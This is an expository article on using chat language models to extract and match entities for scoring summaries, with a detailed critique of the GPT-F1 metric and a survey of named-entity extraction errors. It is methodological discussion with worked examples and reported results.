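# Scoring generated summaries with entities extracted by a chat language model: reliability and failure modes

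## Why entities are used to score summaries

Entity-based scoring measures the quality of a machine-written summary. A program lists the people, places, drugs, symptoms and other named things in the summary, does the same for a second text, and counts the items that appear in both lists. Since about 2023, researchers have often used a chat language model for this work, meaning a system such as GPT or Claude that follows written instructions. Much of the method was developed in medicine, where the alternative is to pay doctors to read every summary.

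The *source* is the document or conversation to be summarized. A *reference summary* is one that people wrote or corrected, and the scorer treats it as the ideal answer. An *entity* is any named thing or concept in a text, though each metric has its own list of entity types.

### What word overlap misses

The usual automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of medical notes, still reports it. ROUGE measures how many words a generated summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

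*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives an example where the reference is "The weather is cold today" and the candidate is "It is freezing today". The two share only "is" and "today", so ROUGE-1 recall is 2/5, or 0.4. ROUGE-2 is zero and ROUGE-L is about 0.44, even though most readers would call the candidate a decent paraphrase. If the candidate is instead "The weather is warm today", which contradicts the reference, four of the five reference words match and ROUGE-1 recall doubles to 0.8.

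*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends using several reference texts instead of one. This helps with "freezing", since one of the references might use the word, but not with "warm". BERTScore compares words by meaning, using numerical representations of each word in its context, but this isn't enough either. In *FactSim*, Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026) tried both scores on short made-up reviews. Both rated "The car is good, it is very fast" as closer to a sentence calling the car not good and not fast than to one calling it great and quick.

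*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence of how much this failure matters on real summaries, rather than toy sentences. Three annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four neural systems and by the BBC's own journalists, and marked every span that the article did not support. For each system, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained such a span. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the annotators' judgments of faithfulness was between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For BERTScore, it was 0.19. These systems all predate chat models, but ROUGE is still calculated the same way.

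One of the articles reported that the Conservative MP Zac Goldsmith had won the party's nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, and it scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. A correct summary of the same article scored higher, at 66.7, but 45.7 is still above every system's average in the study.

Besides turning a nomination into an election win, the system got the first name and the party wrong, and mistakes with names seem to have been typical. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, examined the output of the leading summarizers of the time and found that errors most often involved entity names, numbers and pronouns. Negation errors were rarer. If these are the usual errors in summaries, counting entities is a fairly direct way to measure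 the problem. Findings about 2019 systems don't establish whether current models make the same mix of errors.

Summaries can also be scored with a classifier that estimates whether the source implies the summary. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, this method reached a correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' judgments, well above ROUGE. But the classifier returns a probability, whereas an entity count comes with a list of names that a person can check. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) acknowledges this advantage of entity metrics but criticizes them for reducing everything to one number, regardless of the type of entity or the severity of the error.

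### A count by hand

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a paper on hospital discharge summaries, sorts factual errors into omission, where vital information is missing, and commission, where the summary contradicts the record or makes something up. Recall and precision roughly correspond to these. *Entity recall* is the share of entities in the comparison text that also appear in the generated summary, so omissions lower it. *Entity precision* is the share of entities in the generated summary that also appear in the comparison text, so inventions lower it. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the smaller of the two.

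*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (Xiao and Carenini, 2022) includes a news example with both kinds of error. The article is about a statue of a Royal Marine in Portsmouth, and the reference summary mentions three entities: Royal Marine, Falklands and Portsmouth. The summary generated by PEGASUS, a Google summarizer, describes a campaign to keep "a statue of a Falklands War marine in Hampshire" and mentions two entities, Falklands War and Hampshire.

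If "Falklands War" counts as a match for "Falklands", one of the two generated entities is in the reference, so precision is 1/2. One of the three reference entities is in the generated summary, so recall is 1/3. F1 is 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4.

That count used the reference. Precision against the article itself is also 1/2, because the article mentions the Falklands and never Hampshire. (Portsmouth is in Hampshire, so the invention happens to be true. It still counts as an error.)

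The two comparisons give different scores for another system's summary of the same article, which describes a Royal Marine "marching across the Falklands during the Falklands War Memorial". The summary's three entities, Royal Marine, Falklands and Falklands War Memorial, are all in the article, so precision against the source is 3/3. Against the reference, precision is 2/3 because the reference doesn't mention the memorial, and recall is 2/3 because the summary omits Portsmouth. Neither comparison detects that the summary's sentence is nonsense.

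Precision against the source tests whether a summary invents content, and recall against a reference tests how much it covers of what some person thought important. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) report both in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* and warn that their F1 against the reference does not measure faithfulness. *ASCRIBE* (2026), on Thai clinical notes, makes the same division with units larger than entities. It computes recall from atomic facts (short statements carrying one piece of information each) in physicians' notes, and precision from the consultation transcript.

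Recall against the source is usually a poor measure for long documents, since a good summary drops most of what the source mentions. Xiao and Carenini estimate that only about 10% of the entities in the CNN and Daily Mail articles they used belong in the summary, and about 1.5% of those in scientific papers. Recall against the source makes more sense for a few lines of a medical interview, where nearly every symptom matters.

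### Concept F1 and other scores before chat models

Joshi, Katariya and colleagues (2020) started the medical line of this work with *Dr. Summarize*, which summarized text chats from a telemedicine platform. They split each chat into snippets, typically a doctor's question and the patient's reply, and had doctors write a reference summary for each. An in-house program then identified the medical concepts in the reference and generated summaries by linking words to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large compendium of medical vocabulary. Chintagunta, Katariya and colleagues (2021) reused the metric in *Medically Aware GPT-3 as a Data Generator for Medical Dialogue Summarization* and reported that the vocabulary covers symptoms, disorders, laboratory tests and medications.

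Write C for the set of concepts in a reference summary and Ĉ for the set in the generated one. Then, with sums over all the snippets in the test set:

- Concept recall = Σ|Ĉ ∩ C| / Σ|C|
- Concept precision = Σ|Ĉ ∩ C| / Σ|Ĉ|

Concept F1 combines precision and recall as before. Because the counts are summed across snippets before dividing, a snippet with eight concepts affects the score more than a snippet with one.

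The formula and the accompanying text define false positives differently. The formula compares the generated summary with the reference, but the text describes a false positive as a concept absent from the original conversation. If the generated summary includes a symptom that the patient mentioned but the doctor left out of the reference, it is a false positive under the formula but not under the text's description.

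A list of concepts also doesn't distinguish having a fever from not having one, so Joshi and colleagues added a second score, Negation F1. It measures whether the concepts in the generated summary are correctly affirmed or negated, using NegEx, a set of hand-written rules that look for negating words near a medical term. Two doctors compared the models' summaries with those of a baseline, without knowing which model wrote which. All the models were pointer-generator networks, an older design that can copy words from the source or generate new ones.

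| Model | Concept F1 | Negation F1 | ROUGE-L | Doctors preferred model / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.1 | 70.1 | 52.6 | – |
| With a penalty on generating instead of copying | 72.8 | 67.3 | 55.4 | 37.1% / 18.5% |
| Penalty, plus attention to negating words | 70.9 | 72.2 | 53.5 | 37.7% / 22.7% |
| Penalty, plus explicit negation and concept training | 70.6 | 78.0 | 55.2 | 26.9% / 25.7% |

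The last model had by far the best Negation F1, but the doctors hardly preferred it to the baseline; its sentences were less coherent. ROUGE-L didn't reveal this problem either, since that model's score was almost as high as the best. With four models and 167 test snippets, the table can't settle which metric is better, but it suggests that choosing a model by any one column is risky.

In one snippet, a patient had taken isotretinoin for acne, had stopped five months earlier, and took nothing for bradycardia, a slow heart rate. The baseline's summary included all three concepts but said the patient had been "off of bradycardia" for five months. The second model's summary left out bradycardia and got the rest right, so it scores lower on concept recall even though it is the better summary.

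Work on news used named entities, mostly people, places and organizations. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) wanted to catch names that appear in a summary but not in its source. For example, one summary said that Italians and the Dutch drink less coffee than people in the UK, but the article never mentioned the UK. They tagged the names with spaCy, a free language-processing library, and then looked for each one in the source. They counted any shared part of a name as a match, so "Obama" would match "Barack Obama".

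They also showed that the score could detect an improvement that ROUGE did not. When they removed training sentences whose entities had no match in the source, precision against the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2% on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. ROUGE-1 barely changed, going from 45.6 to 45.4.

However, the loose matching rule can overstate recall. In the statue example, it matches "Falklands War Memorial" to the reference because both contain "Falklands". All three generated entities then count as matches. Nan and colleagues divide the number of matches by the size of the reference list, so recall is 3/3 even though Portsmouth is still missing.

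Reference summaries can contain entities that are missing from the source article. Nan and colleagues found that only 79% of the entities in the XSum references appear in the articles, because each reference is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset's builders removed from the source. A summarizer that invents nothing can't reach full recall against a reference with missing entities. Xiao and Carenini, who also used spaCy, put the figure for the same dataset at about 40%. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Nan and colleagues accepted partial names and excluded dates, times and numerals, which are hard to match because writers express them in so many ways. The 39-point gap suggests that an entity score means little without a list of the entity types counted and the rule used to match them.

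### What researchers hoped chat models would add

Each of these tools used a fixed definition of an entity. Joshi and colleagues' program depended on a medical vocabulary. Narayan and colleagues used a tagger trained on hand-labelled news text, with separate patterns for dates and numbers. To count something else, such as product features in customer reviews, a team would have had to label examples and train a new tagger.

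Describing the entity in a prompt should be enough for a chat model to extract it. Anghinoni and Sanchez asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to pair products or features with one-word descriptions, and gave it no training data. It turned "not fast at all" into "slow", which handles negation and paraphrase in one step.

Researchers also hoped that a language model could match entities that are worded differently. In *Generating medically-accurate summaries of patient-provider dialogue*, Nair, Schumacher and Kannan (2023) point out that a verbatim comparison fails to match "back pain" with "pain in the back", and their GPT-F1 metric uses GPT-3 both to list the entities and to match them.

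A model used as an *extractor* only lists what a text contains, and the score is then calculated arithmetically. An *LLM judge* reads the whole text and grades it directly. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* uses both approaches. A model grades a summary from 1 to 5 for coverage, accuracy and usability, and separately splits it into at most 60 claims to be checked one by one against the clinician's version.

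## How the GPT-F1 metric computes an entity score

Nair and colleagues developed GPT-F1 to evaluate MEDSUM-ENT, their system for summarizing text chats between doctors and patients on a telehealth platform. They published the prompts, so a reader can trace the whole calculation for one section of a summary.

In MEDSUM-ENT, GPT-3 first lists the medical entities in the patient's opening message and in each later exchange, and labels each one as present, absent or unknown. Another prompt, the entity resolver, then corrects the unknown list, for example by removing a cough that the patient has confirmed elsewhere in the chat. Finally, GPT-3 writes the summary from the chat and the lists. The baseline is a single prompt that asks GPT-3 for the whole summary.

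Both methods produce six sections: demographics and social circumstances, the reason for the visit, pertinent positives (symptoms the patient has), pertinent negatives (symptoms the patient denies), pertinent unknowns, and medical history. GPT-F1 compares each of the last four with the same section of a reference summary. Nair and colleagues skipped the first two because the output there was accurate and nearly identical in all experiments. One of their examples, a chat about asthma, doesn't quite fit that description. MEDSUM-ENT's demographics section mentions that the patient has no insurance but omits the patient's weight, 340 pounds, while the plain prompt's section gives the weight but omits the lack of insurance.

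### Listing the entities

The extraction prompt (Prompt 6 in the paper) contains one section of a summary, its heading, and an instruction to extract "symptoms, diseases, conditions, allergies, lab tests, etc.", which covers drugs only under "etc." Four worked examples follow, with placeholders in place of symptoms. In the first, a patient reports "no" before each of several concepts, and the correct answer lists the concepts without the word "no". In another, the patient has had a symptom for five days and had a test in May 2021, and the answer omits both the duration and the date.

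One of the published chats is with a woman who has symptoms of a urinary tract infection. She denies six things: fever, blood in the urine, a foul smell, difficulty passing urine, itching, and pain in her side below the ribs. MEDSUM-ENT's section of negatives reads "Patient reports no fever, no difficulty passing urine, no vulvar pruritus, and no hematuria." An extractor that follows the examples returns this list:

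- fever
- difficulty passing urine
- vulvar pruritus
- hematuria

It would return the same list for a patient who had all four. After extraction, only the section heading shows that she denied them.

### Matching them

The matching prompt (Prompt 7) contains the text of one section, the entities extracted from it, and those extracted from the corresponding section of the other summary. GPT-3 has to decide which entities on the second list appear in the first list or the text. Rewordings count as matches if they are clinically equivalent, and the prompt gives "COVID" and "COVID-19" as an example.

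Including the text partly protects the metric against missed entities. If the extractor overlooks "fever" in the reference, the matcher can still find it there when it checks the entities from the generated summary. If an entity is missing from the list being checked, the omission goes uncorrected because the matcher never looks for it.

Nair and colleagues illustrate the matching with a made-up example. The generated summary is "Patient has back pain and COVID-19"; in the reference, the patient has COVID "and some pain in the backside". They list the extracted entities as "back pain" and "COVID-19" for the summary, and "COVID" and "pain in the back" for the reference. GPT-F1 should find a match for both entities in each list, giving a perfect score.

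In this example, extraction changed "backside" to "back", although "backside" ordinarily means the buttocks. If the list had kept the original word, a strict matcher could reasonably have accepted only COVID, which would have halved the score. Extraction can therefore determine the result of a doubtful match before matching begins.

### The arithmetic

The matcher runs once in each direction. When it looks for the reference entities in the generated summary, it finds some (TP_ref) and misses others (FN). When it looks for the generated entities in the reference, it again finds some (TP_gen), and the rest are false positives (FP). Then:

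- GPT-Recall = TP_ref / (TP_ref + FN)
- GPT-Precision = TP_gen / (TP_gen + FP)
- GPT-F1 = the harmonic mean of GPT-Precision and GPT-Recall

Suppose the reference for the urinary infection chat lists all six denials. If the matcher accepts "hematuria" for blood in the urine and "vulvar pruritus" for itching, it finds four of the six reference entities, so recall is 4/6. All four generated entities are in the reference, so precision is 4/4, and F1 is 0.8. The plain prompt's summary lists the same four denials in everyday words, so it also gets 0.8, although ROUGE would have scored the two summaries quite differently.

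The formulas need two counts of true positives because two summaries can divide the same content into different numbers of entities. Suppose the reference lists abdominal pain, nausea and chills, and the generated summary lists lower abdominal pain, pain below the belly button, and nausea. All three generated entities have a match, so precision is 3/3. Only two of the three reference entities have one, so recall is 2/3. The formula of Nan and colleagues would give a recall of 3/3, as in the statue example, and can exceed 1, whereas GPT-Recall can't.

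Nair and colleagues don't specify whether they added up the counts over all encounters before dividing, as Concept F1 does, or calculated F1 for each encounter and averaged the results. They also give no rule for empty sections, a problem most likely to arise in the section of unknowns. If a patient was sure about everything, the reference has no unknowns and recall is 0/0. A team that counts this as 1 will get a different score from a team that counts it as 0 or drops the case.

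### Present or absent

Because GPT-F1 relies on headings, it can penalize a summary that puts a symptom in the wrong section. The plain prompt's summary of the urinary infection chat reports pain below the ribs as a positive, although the patient denied it. If the reference lists this pain among the negatives, GPT-F1 counts a false positive in the positives section and a miss in the negatives section.

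The metric works much less well when the mistake is inside a section. In *DERA*, a slightly earlier paper that used the same metric, Nair, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 insert errors into summaries. In one summary, the section for negatives originally stated that the patient had not had a COVID-19 vaccination. The corrupted version stated, under the same heading, that the patient had received the vaccine. The extractor would list the vaccine in both cases, and the two would match. The matcher receives the contradictory sentence, but its instructions are only to check whether the concept can be found there.

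The medical history section is the most exposed to lost negation because its heading doesn't show whether a condition is present or absent. "No history of asthma" and "history of asthma" both become "asthma". Joshi and colleagues used a separate Negation F1 for such cases, but GPT-F1 omits it. The omission is strange because Nair and colleagues set out to measure both the concepts and their affirmation status, and MEDSUM-ENT explicitly prompts for that status when extracting entities.

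The metric can also count a harmless difference in placement as an error. In the asthma chat, MEDSUM-ENT put the patient's sinus problems under positives and the plain prompt put them under medical history. Whichever of these sections the reference uses, one summary loses points in two sections for information that both summaries contain. This may partly explain why scores for medical history are so low.

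### The published scores

Nair and colleagues tested the methods on 100 encounters, averaging 46 turns each, about common complaints such as urinary infections, back pain and toothache. They used text-davinci-002, an older GPT-3 model, to draft the reference summaries, which physicians then corrected. The summaries being tested came from the newer text-davinci-003.

The summarizer ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the metric at 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At 0 the model takes the most likely word each time, so scoring the same summary twice should give almost the same result. Running the summarizer again at 0.7 would produce a different summary, but each experiment ran only once.

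The MEDSUM-ENT variants differ in how many worked examples are in the prompts that extract entities from the chat ("3-shot" means three) and in whether the program picks the examples at random or by similarity to the current patient and text ("semantic"). The table shows the plain prompt and four of the seven variants.

| Method | Positives | Negatives | Unknowns | History | Average GPT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
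| Plain prompt, no examples | 72.9 | 71.7 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 58.5 |
| 3-shot random, no resolver | 72.1 | 69.4 | 46.4 | 45.8 | 58.4 |
| 3-shot random, with resolver | 72.2 | 70.9 | 55.8 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| 3-shot semantic, with resolver | 71.9 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 57.6 |
| 5-shot semantic, with resolver | 71.8 | 70.2 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 58.7 |

The best variant averages 62.3, compared with 58.5 for the plain prompt. The entire gain comes from the unknowns and medical history sections. The plain prompt scores highest of any method on both the positives and negatives sections, where a doctor would look first for the patient's symptoms.

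The average is the simple mean of the four section scores, however many entities each section contains. In the urinary infection chat, MEDSUM-ENT's summary has about a dozen positives and just two unknowns, but the two sections count equally, so a single unknown affects the average several times as much as a single positive. A mean weighted by the number of entities would probably have shown a smaller improvement, or none.

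Nair and colleagues write that MEDSUM-ENT's average is consistently above that of the plain prompt, but two of the seven variants have lower averages, 57.6 and 58.4. They also swap the scores for unknowns with and without the entity resolver, giving 46.4 with it and 55.8 without it. In the table, the score is 55.8 with the resolver and 46.4 without it, which agrees with their conclusion that the resolver helps. The mistake is also in the published workshop version.

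The resolver comparison is the cleanest in the table because the two rows differ only in the resolver, but each row is a single run. The researchers were surprised that randomly chosen examples did better than similar ones, by 4.7 points in the 3-shot case, but this result also comes from single runs. They suggest that varied examples are more useful, which may be true, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much of a gap this size is due to chance.

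### What the doctors preferred

Four doctors from a telehealth platform also compared MEDSUM-ENT's summaries with the plain prompt's on 50 encounters, and preferred MEDSUM-ENT's 66% to 34%. They read summaries from the 5-shot semantic variant, whose average GPT-F1 was 58.7, only 0.2 points higher than the plain prompt's.

GPT-F1 may have missed an improvement that was obvious to doctors, but the study can't establish this. If the doctors gave one verdict per encounter, 66% is 33 out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from just over 50% to just under 80%, so their preference could have been slight.

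The doctors also applied broader criteria than GPT-F1 does. Their instructions told them to consider thoroughness, accuracy, missing information, harmful additions, and which summary was "stylistically preferable and/or easier to read". GPT-F1 doesn't measure style. If two summaries contain the same entities but one is better written, doctors should prefer that one even though the GPT-F1 scores are equal, and both results would be correct.

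Some of the difference may come from content that the metric discards. In the urinary infection chat, MEDSUM-ENT's summary includes the patient's nausea, her low back pain, and the onset of her symptoms two weeks ago, all of which the plain prompt's summary omits. The nausea and back pain can count toward the GPT-F1 score, but the two weeks can't, because the extraction prompt removes durations.

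The doctors could also see the chat, whereas GPT-F1 uses only the reference, so a true detail that the physicians left out of the reference lowers precision. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) measured this effect with a method that only adds text to draft therapy notes. On MedCon, another score based on medical concepts, recall rose, but precision fell from 12.74 to 11.28 and F1 from 18.82 to 17.46. The transcripts supported most of the added claims, but the therapists' reference notes were short, with a median of 881 characters.

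Nair and colleagues could have run a better test by checking, for each of the 50 encounters, whether the doctors chose the summary with the higher GPT-F1, but they report no such analysis. The doctors also didn't read the variant that scored 62.3, so it's unknown whether they would have preferred it to the one that scored 58.7.

The doctors judged that 40% of MEDSUM-ENT's summaries captured all the relevant information, 48% most of it, and 12% some of it. They also found that 28% contained incorrect information that could harm the patient if another clinician acted on it. Typical problems were missed medication allergies and symptoms marked as absent that the patient had. Nair and colleagues describe this as consistent with the GPT-F1 scores of about 70 for positives and negatives. That consistency is weak because the doctors answered the harm question only for MEDSUM-ENT. There is no harm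 figure for the plain prompt, which had slightly higher scores in those two sections, so the summaries doctors preferred could have been either more or less dangerous than the others.

The 28% shouldn't be read as an estimate for current systems. In *DERA*, four physicians flagged only 2% of GPT-4's summaries as potentially harmful. That study used a different sample of 50 encounters, and the researchers warned against generalizing from it. Such figures also depend on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial note-writing products on 142 consultations and found that 28% to 97% of sampled notes had a verified failure, depending on the standard.

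### GPT-3 in every role

GPT-3 models wrote the summaries, drafted the references and computed the metric. The drafting is probably the biggest concern. If text-davinci-002 left out a symptom and the physician didn't notice, the symptom is missing from the reference. A summary from text-davinci-003 then loses precision if it includes the symptom and isn't penalized if it leaves it out.

How often this happened depends on how carefully the physicians edited, and later studies of doctors editing machine drafts have had mixed results. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025)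 found signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among nine eye doctors editing drafted answers to patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited the AI's notes, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in quality of care measures such as the appropriateness of diagnoses and management plans.

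So a reference "edited by physicians" may still leave out what the draft left out. The remedy would be to write some references from scratch and see whether the scores change.

As with the references, text-davinci-002 drafted the example summaries in MEDSUM-ENT's prompts and physicians edited them. Such an example could teach the summarizer to imitate the style of the references. But adding one to the plain prompt lowered its average from 58.5 to 57.7, so it doesn't seem to have helped much.

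A GPT-3 metric may favour GPT-3 summaries, but this is harder to judge. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. However, those models were grading summaries, not listing and matching entities. Text-davinci-003 wrote both sets of summaries that Nair and colleagues compared, so a general preference for its writing would mostly cancel out. Such a preference would matter in a comparison of GPT-3 with another company's model.

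These worries would be easier to settle if Nair and colleagues had tested the metric itself. They didn't compare the extractor's lists with lists made by people, or the matcher's decisions with a doctor's. They do acknowledge that they used few annotators and that reporting agreement between annotators would have helped.

*DERA* comes closest to testing the metric. It treats GPT-4's summaries of 500 encounters as the truth and uses GPT-4 to corrupt them at three levels of severity. The corrupted summaries had an average GPT-F1 of 85.2 at the lowest level, 77.4 at the middle one and 66.1 at the highest. The average rose to between 93 and 97 after two GPT-4 agents discussed and corrected the errors.

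The score therefore falls as a summary gets worse, which is a minimum requirement for such a metric. But the researchers didn't count the planted errors, so we can't tell whether it fell by the right amount. Reading GPT-F1 as a grade can also mislead, because the score depends heavily on how closely the reference resembles the summary to begin with. Summaries that GPT-4 had been told to corrupt heavily still averaged 66.1 against their own originals, higher than the 62.3 that the best version of MEDSUM-ENT reached against references edited by physicians.

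Doctors in that study preferred the revised summaries to the initial ones 90% to 10%, but they read GPT-4's ordinary summaries, not the corrupted ones. Their preference supports the revision method but doesn't test GPT-F1.

Some of the same researchers checked a later metric against doctors' judgments. In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list facts from doctor-patient conversations and decide which ones a summary had omitted. Three doctors reviewed 330 of these facts and agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of the omission decisions. An equivalent figure for GPT-F1's matcher would have made its scores much easier to interpret.

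It's too late to get that figure for the original metric. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as shut down on 4 January 2024, and their recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was due to be shut down on 28 September 2026. Nair and colleagues also couldn't release the chats, which are private medical data. The prompts still work with other models, but anyone who uses them has to validate the new combination of prompts and model.

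## What language models get wrong when they extract entities

Nair and colleagues didn't compare GPT-3's entity lists with lists made by people, but researchers have made this comparison for many other models. In named entity recognition, a model must find every entity in a text and give it a type, such as person or location. Human annotators label the same text, and F1 measures how well the model agrees with them. Usually an answer counts as correct only if it has the right type and covers exactly the same words as the annotators' label. An entity score for summaries doesn't need such exact matches, so a low F1 can overstate how much a model's extraction errors would affect that score.

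### Types of error

*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) illustrates the possible errors with a sentence from football news: "Inter will be without suspended French defender Joceyln [sic] Angloma." The correct answer has three entities. The Italian club Inter is an organization, Angloma is a person, and "French" is miscellaneous, a type that includes nationalities.

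| Error | What the model marks |
|---|---|
| None | Inter (organization), French (miscellaneous), Joceyln Angloma (person) |
| Missed entity | Inter and Joceyln Angloma, but not French |
| Invented entity | All three, plus Milan, which isn't in the sentence |
| Phrase that doesn't count as an entity | All three, plus "suspended" |
| Wrong type | Inter as a location |
| Invented type | Joceyln Angloma as a "player" |
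| Boundary too wide | "defender Joceyln Angloma" |
| Boundary too narrow | "Angloma" |
| Partial overlap | "defender Joceyln" |

When a model lists a phrase that isn't an entity, the mistake is usually less obvious than listing "suspended". In another sentence, a player has a contract to play for New South Wales in the Super 12. One model marked "Super 12" as miscellaneous, which counted as an error because the annotators hadn't marked it. But the Super 12 was a rugby competition, and the model's instructions define "miscellaneous" to include events, so the model was arguably right.

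### Fine-tuned models

Zhan and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families, all released in 2024 or 2025. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further on labelled examples) using four datasets. In CoNLL2003 and OntoNotes 5.0, which contain general text, the entities are flat, meaning they never overlap. In ACE2005 (general) and GENIA (biomedical), one entity can be nested inside another. For example, "myeloid PU.1 binding site" is a piece of DNA, and the PU.1 inside it is a protein.

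They also compared five output formats. The table gives the average F1 of the eight models.

| Output format | Flat datasets | Nested datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence, with brackets around each entity | 91.91 | 82.85 |
| The sentence, with XML tags around each entity | 91.71 | 82.67 |
| A list of entities for each type | 90.78 | 81.69 |
| A list that numbers repeated mentions | 91.17 | 80.07 |
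| A list with the character position of each entity | 53.91 | 34.53 |

The drop to 53.91 occurred mostly because the models couldn't count characters reliably, even when they found the right words. When Zhan and colleagues ignored the positions and checked only the words and types, the average rose from 61.62 to 92.41 on CoNLL2003 and from 46.20 to 86.77 on OntoNotes. Between 81% and 90% of the wrong positions were off by three characters or fewer.

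Smaller models have the same difficulty. In *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, Epron, Coulet and Alam (2026) fine-tuned models of half a billion and one billion parameters on eight biomedical datasets. Three formats that rely on positions scored below 15, while the best format reached 80. However, in *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models*, Lv, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that asking for positions instead of brackets lowered scores by only two to three points. The difference may be due to training length, since Lv, Luo and colleagues trained for 15 passes through the data and Zhan and colleagues for only two.

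Most entity metrics for summaries have the model return a plain list. The closest format in the table, a separate list for each entity type, scores only about one point below the bracket format, so using a list doesn't seem to hurt extraction much.

CoNLL2003 is old enough that the models had probably seen parts of it before. To test whether they were reciting memorized labels, Zhan and colleagues replaced the type names with the letters A to D before fine-tuning. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, so the models probably didn't rely on remembered pairs of entities and types, though they could still have remembered which words the annotators marked.

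The researchers compared the errors of LLaMA3.1-8B with those of BERT-MRC, an older and smaller tagger that treats entity extraction as answering questions about a text. The table breaks down each model's errors on CoNLL2003. Each boundary figure is the total minus the other error types.

| Error | LLaMA3.1-8B | BERT-MRC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| Phrase the annotators hadn't marked | 25.2% | 11.1% |
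| Wrong boundary | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| Missed entity | 13.7% | 45.5% |
| Invented entity or type | 0% | 0% |

These are shares of each model's errors, not error rates. But the two models had similar F1 scores, 93.85 and 93.04, so they probably made similar numbers of errors. If so, LLaMA missed far fewer entities than BERT-MRC and listed more phrases that the annotators hadn't marked. For example, LLaMA found the rugby player Marcello Cuttitta, whom BERT-MRC missed.

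Many of LLaMA's type errors come from not following the dataset's labeling conventions. For example, it marked "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, which is reasonable because the Permian is an oil-producing region of the United States. The annotators marked it as miscellaneous because the dataset's rules put adjectives derived from names in that category.

### Prompted models

Metrics such as GPT-F1 prompt a general chat model without fine-tuning it, so these error shares may not apply to them. The same eight models scored far lower when Zhan and colleagues prompted them with five examples instead of fine-tuning them.

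In *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without any tuning scored 75.3 on 300 sentences from CoNLL2003. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 93.4 on the full test set. *DE-NER* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested older commercial models on CoNLL2003 without examples. GPT-3.5 scored 70.6, and GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, scored 75.5.

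For more recent models, the most detailed results come from legal text. In *IntLawNER*, Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli (2026) asked nine models to find seven types of legal reference, such as treaties, court decisions and domestic laws, in documents from the UN Security Council and two international courts. The prompt always defined the types, and in a second test it also included five examples the researchers chose to illustrate difficult cases.

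| Model | F1 without examples | F1 with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3 | 87.1 |

With examples, the best prompted models did slightly better than the best fine-tuned tagger, which scored 84.9. Sonnet went from the worst model in the table to the second best, so a lack of ability can't explain its low initial score. Much of the improvement came from entity types that are easy to confuse. Opus 4.6's score on "soft law" (non-binding documents such as declarations) rose from 17.5 to 70.8, although the test set has only 37 of these. The newer Opus 4.7 did no better than 4.6.

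The benchmark may favour Opus 4.6 because that model drafted the labels, which people then corrected. GPT-5.5 still beat it without examples, so any advantage was probably modest.

The final dataset has 8,094 entities. The reviewers accepted 7,250 exactly as Opus had marked them, changed the boundary of 289, the type of 201, and both for 29, and added 325 that Opus had missed. The totals imply that they also deleted roughly 300 that Opus shouldn't have marked. Cohen's kappa between the model and the reviewers was 0.964, but Skura and colleagues calculated it only for entities whose boundaries already agreed, which excludes every missed entity.

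In that dataset, then, misses and extras were about equally common. In Chaganti's results, misses were much more common than extras. A panel of three large models labelled 93 news articles, most of them several thousand characters long, and entities marked by at least two models were kept. A human check then added 143 missed entities and deleted 22. Precision was 98.7% and recall 91.9%, but both figures are probably too high because the human check started from the panel's own labels. Requiring two votes also tends to remove extras. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that a prompted model over-extracts just because a fine-tuned LLaMA does.

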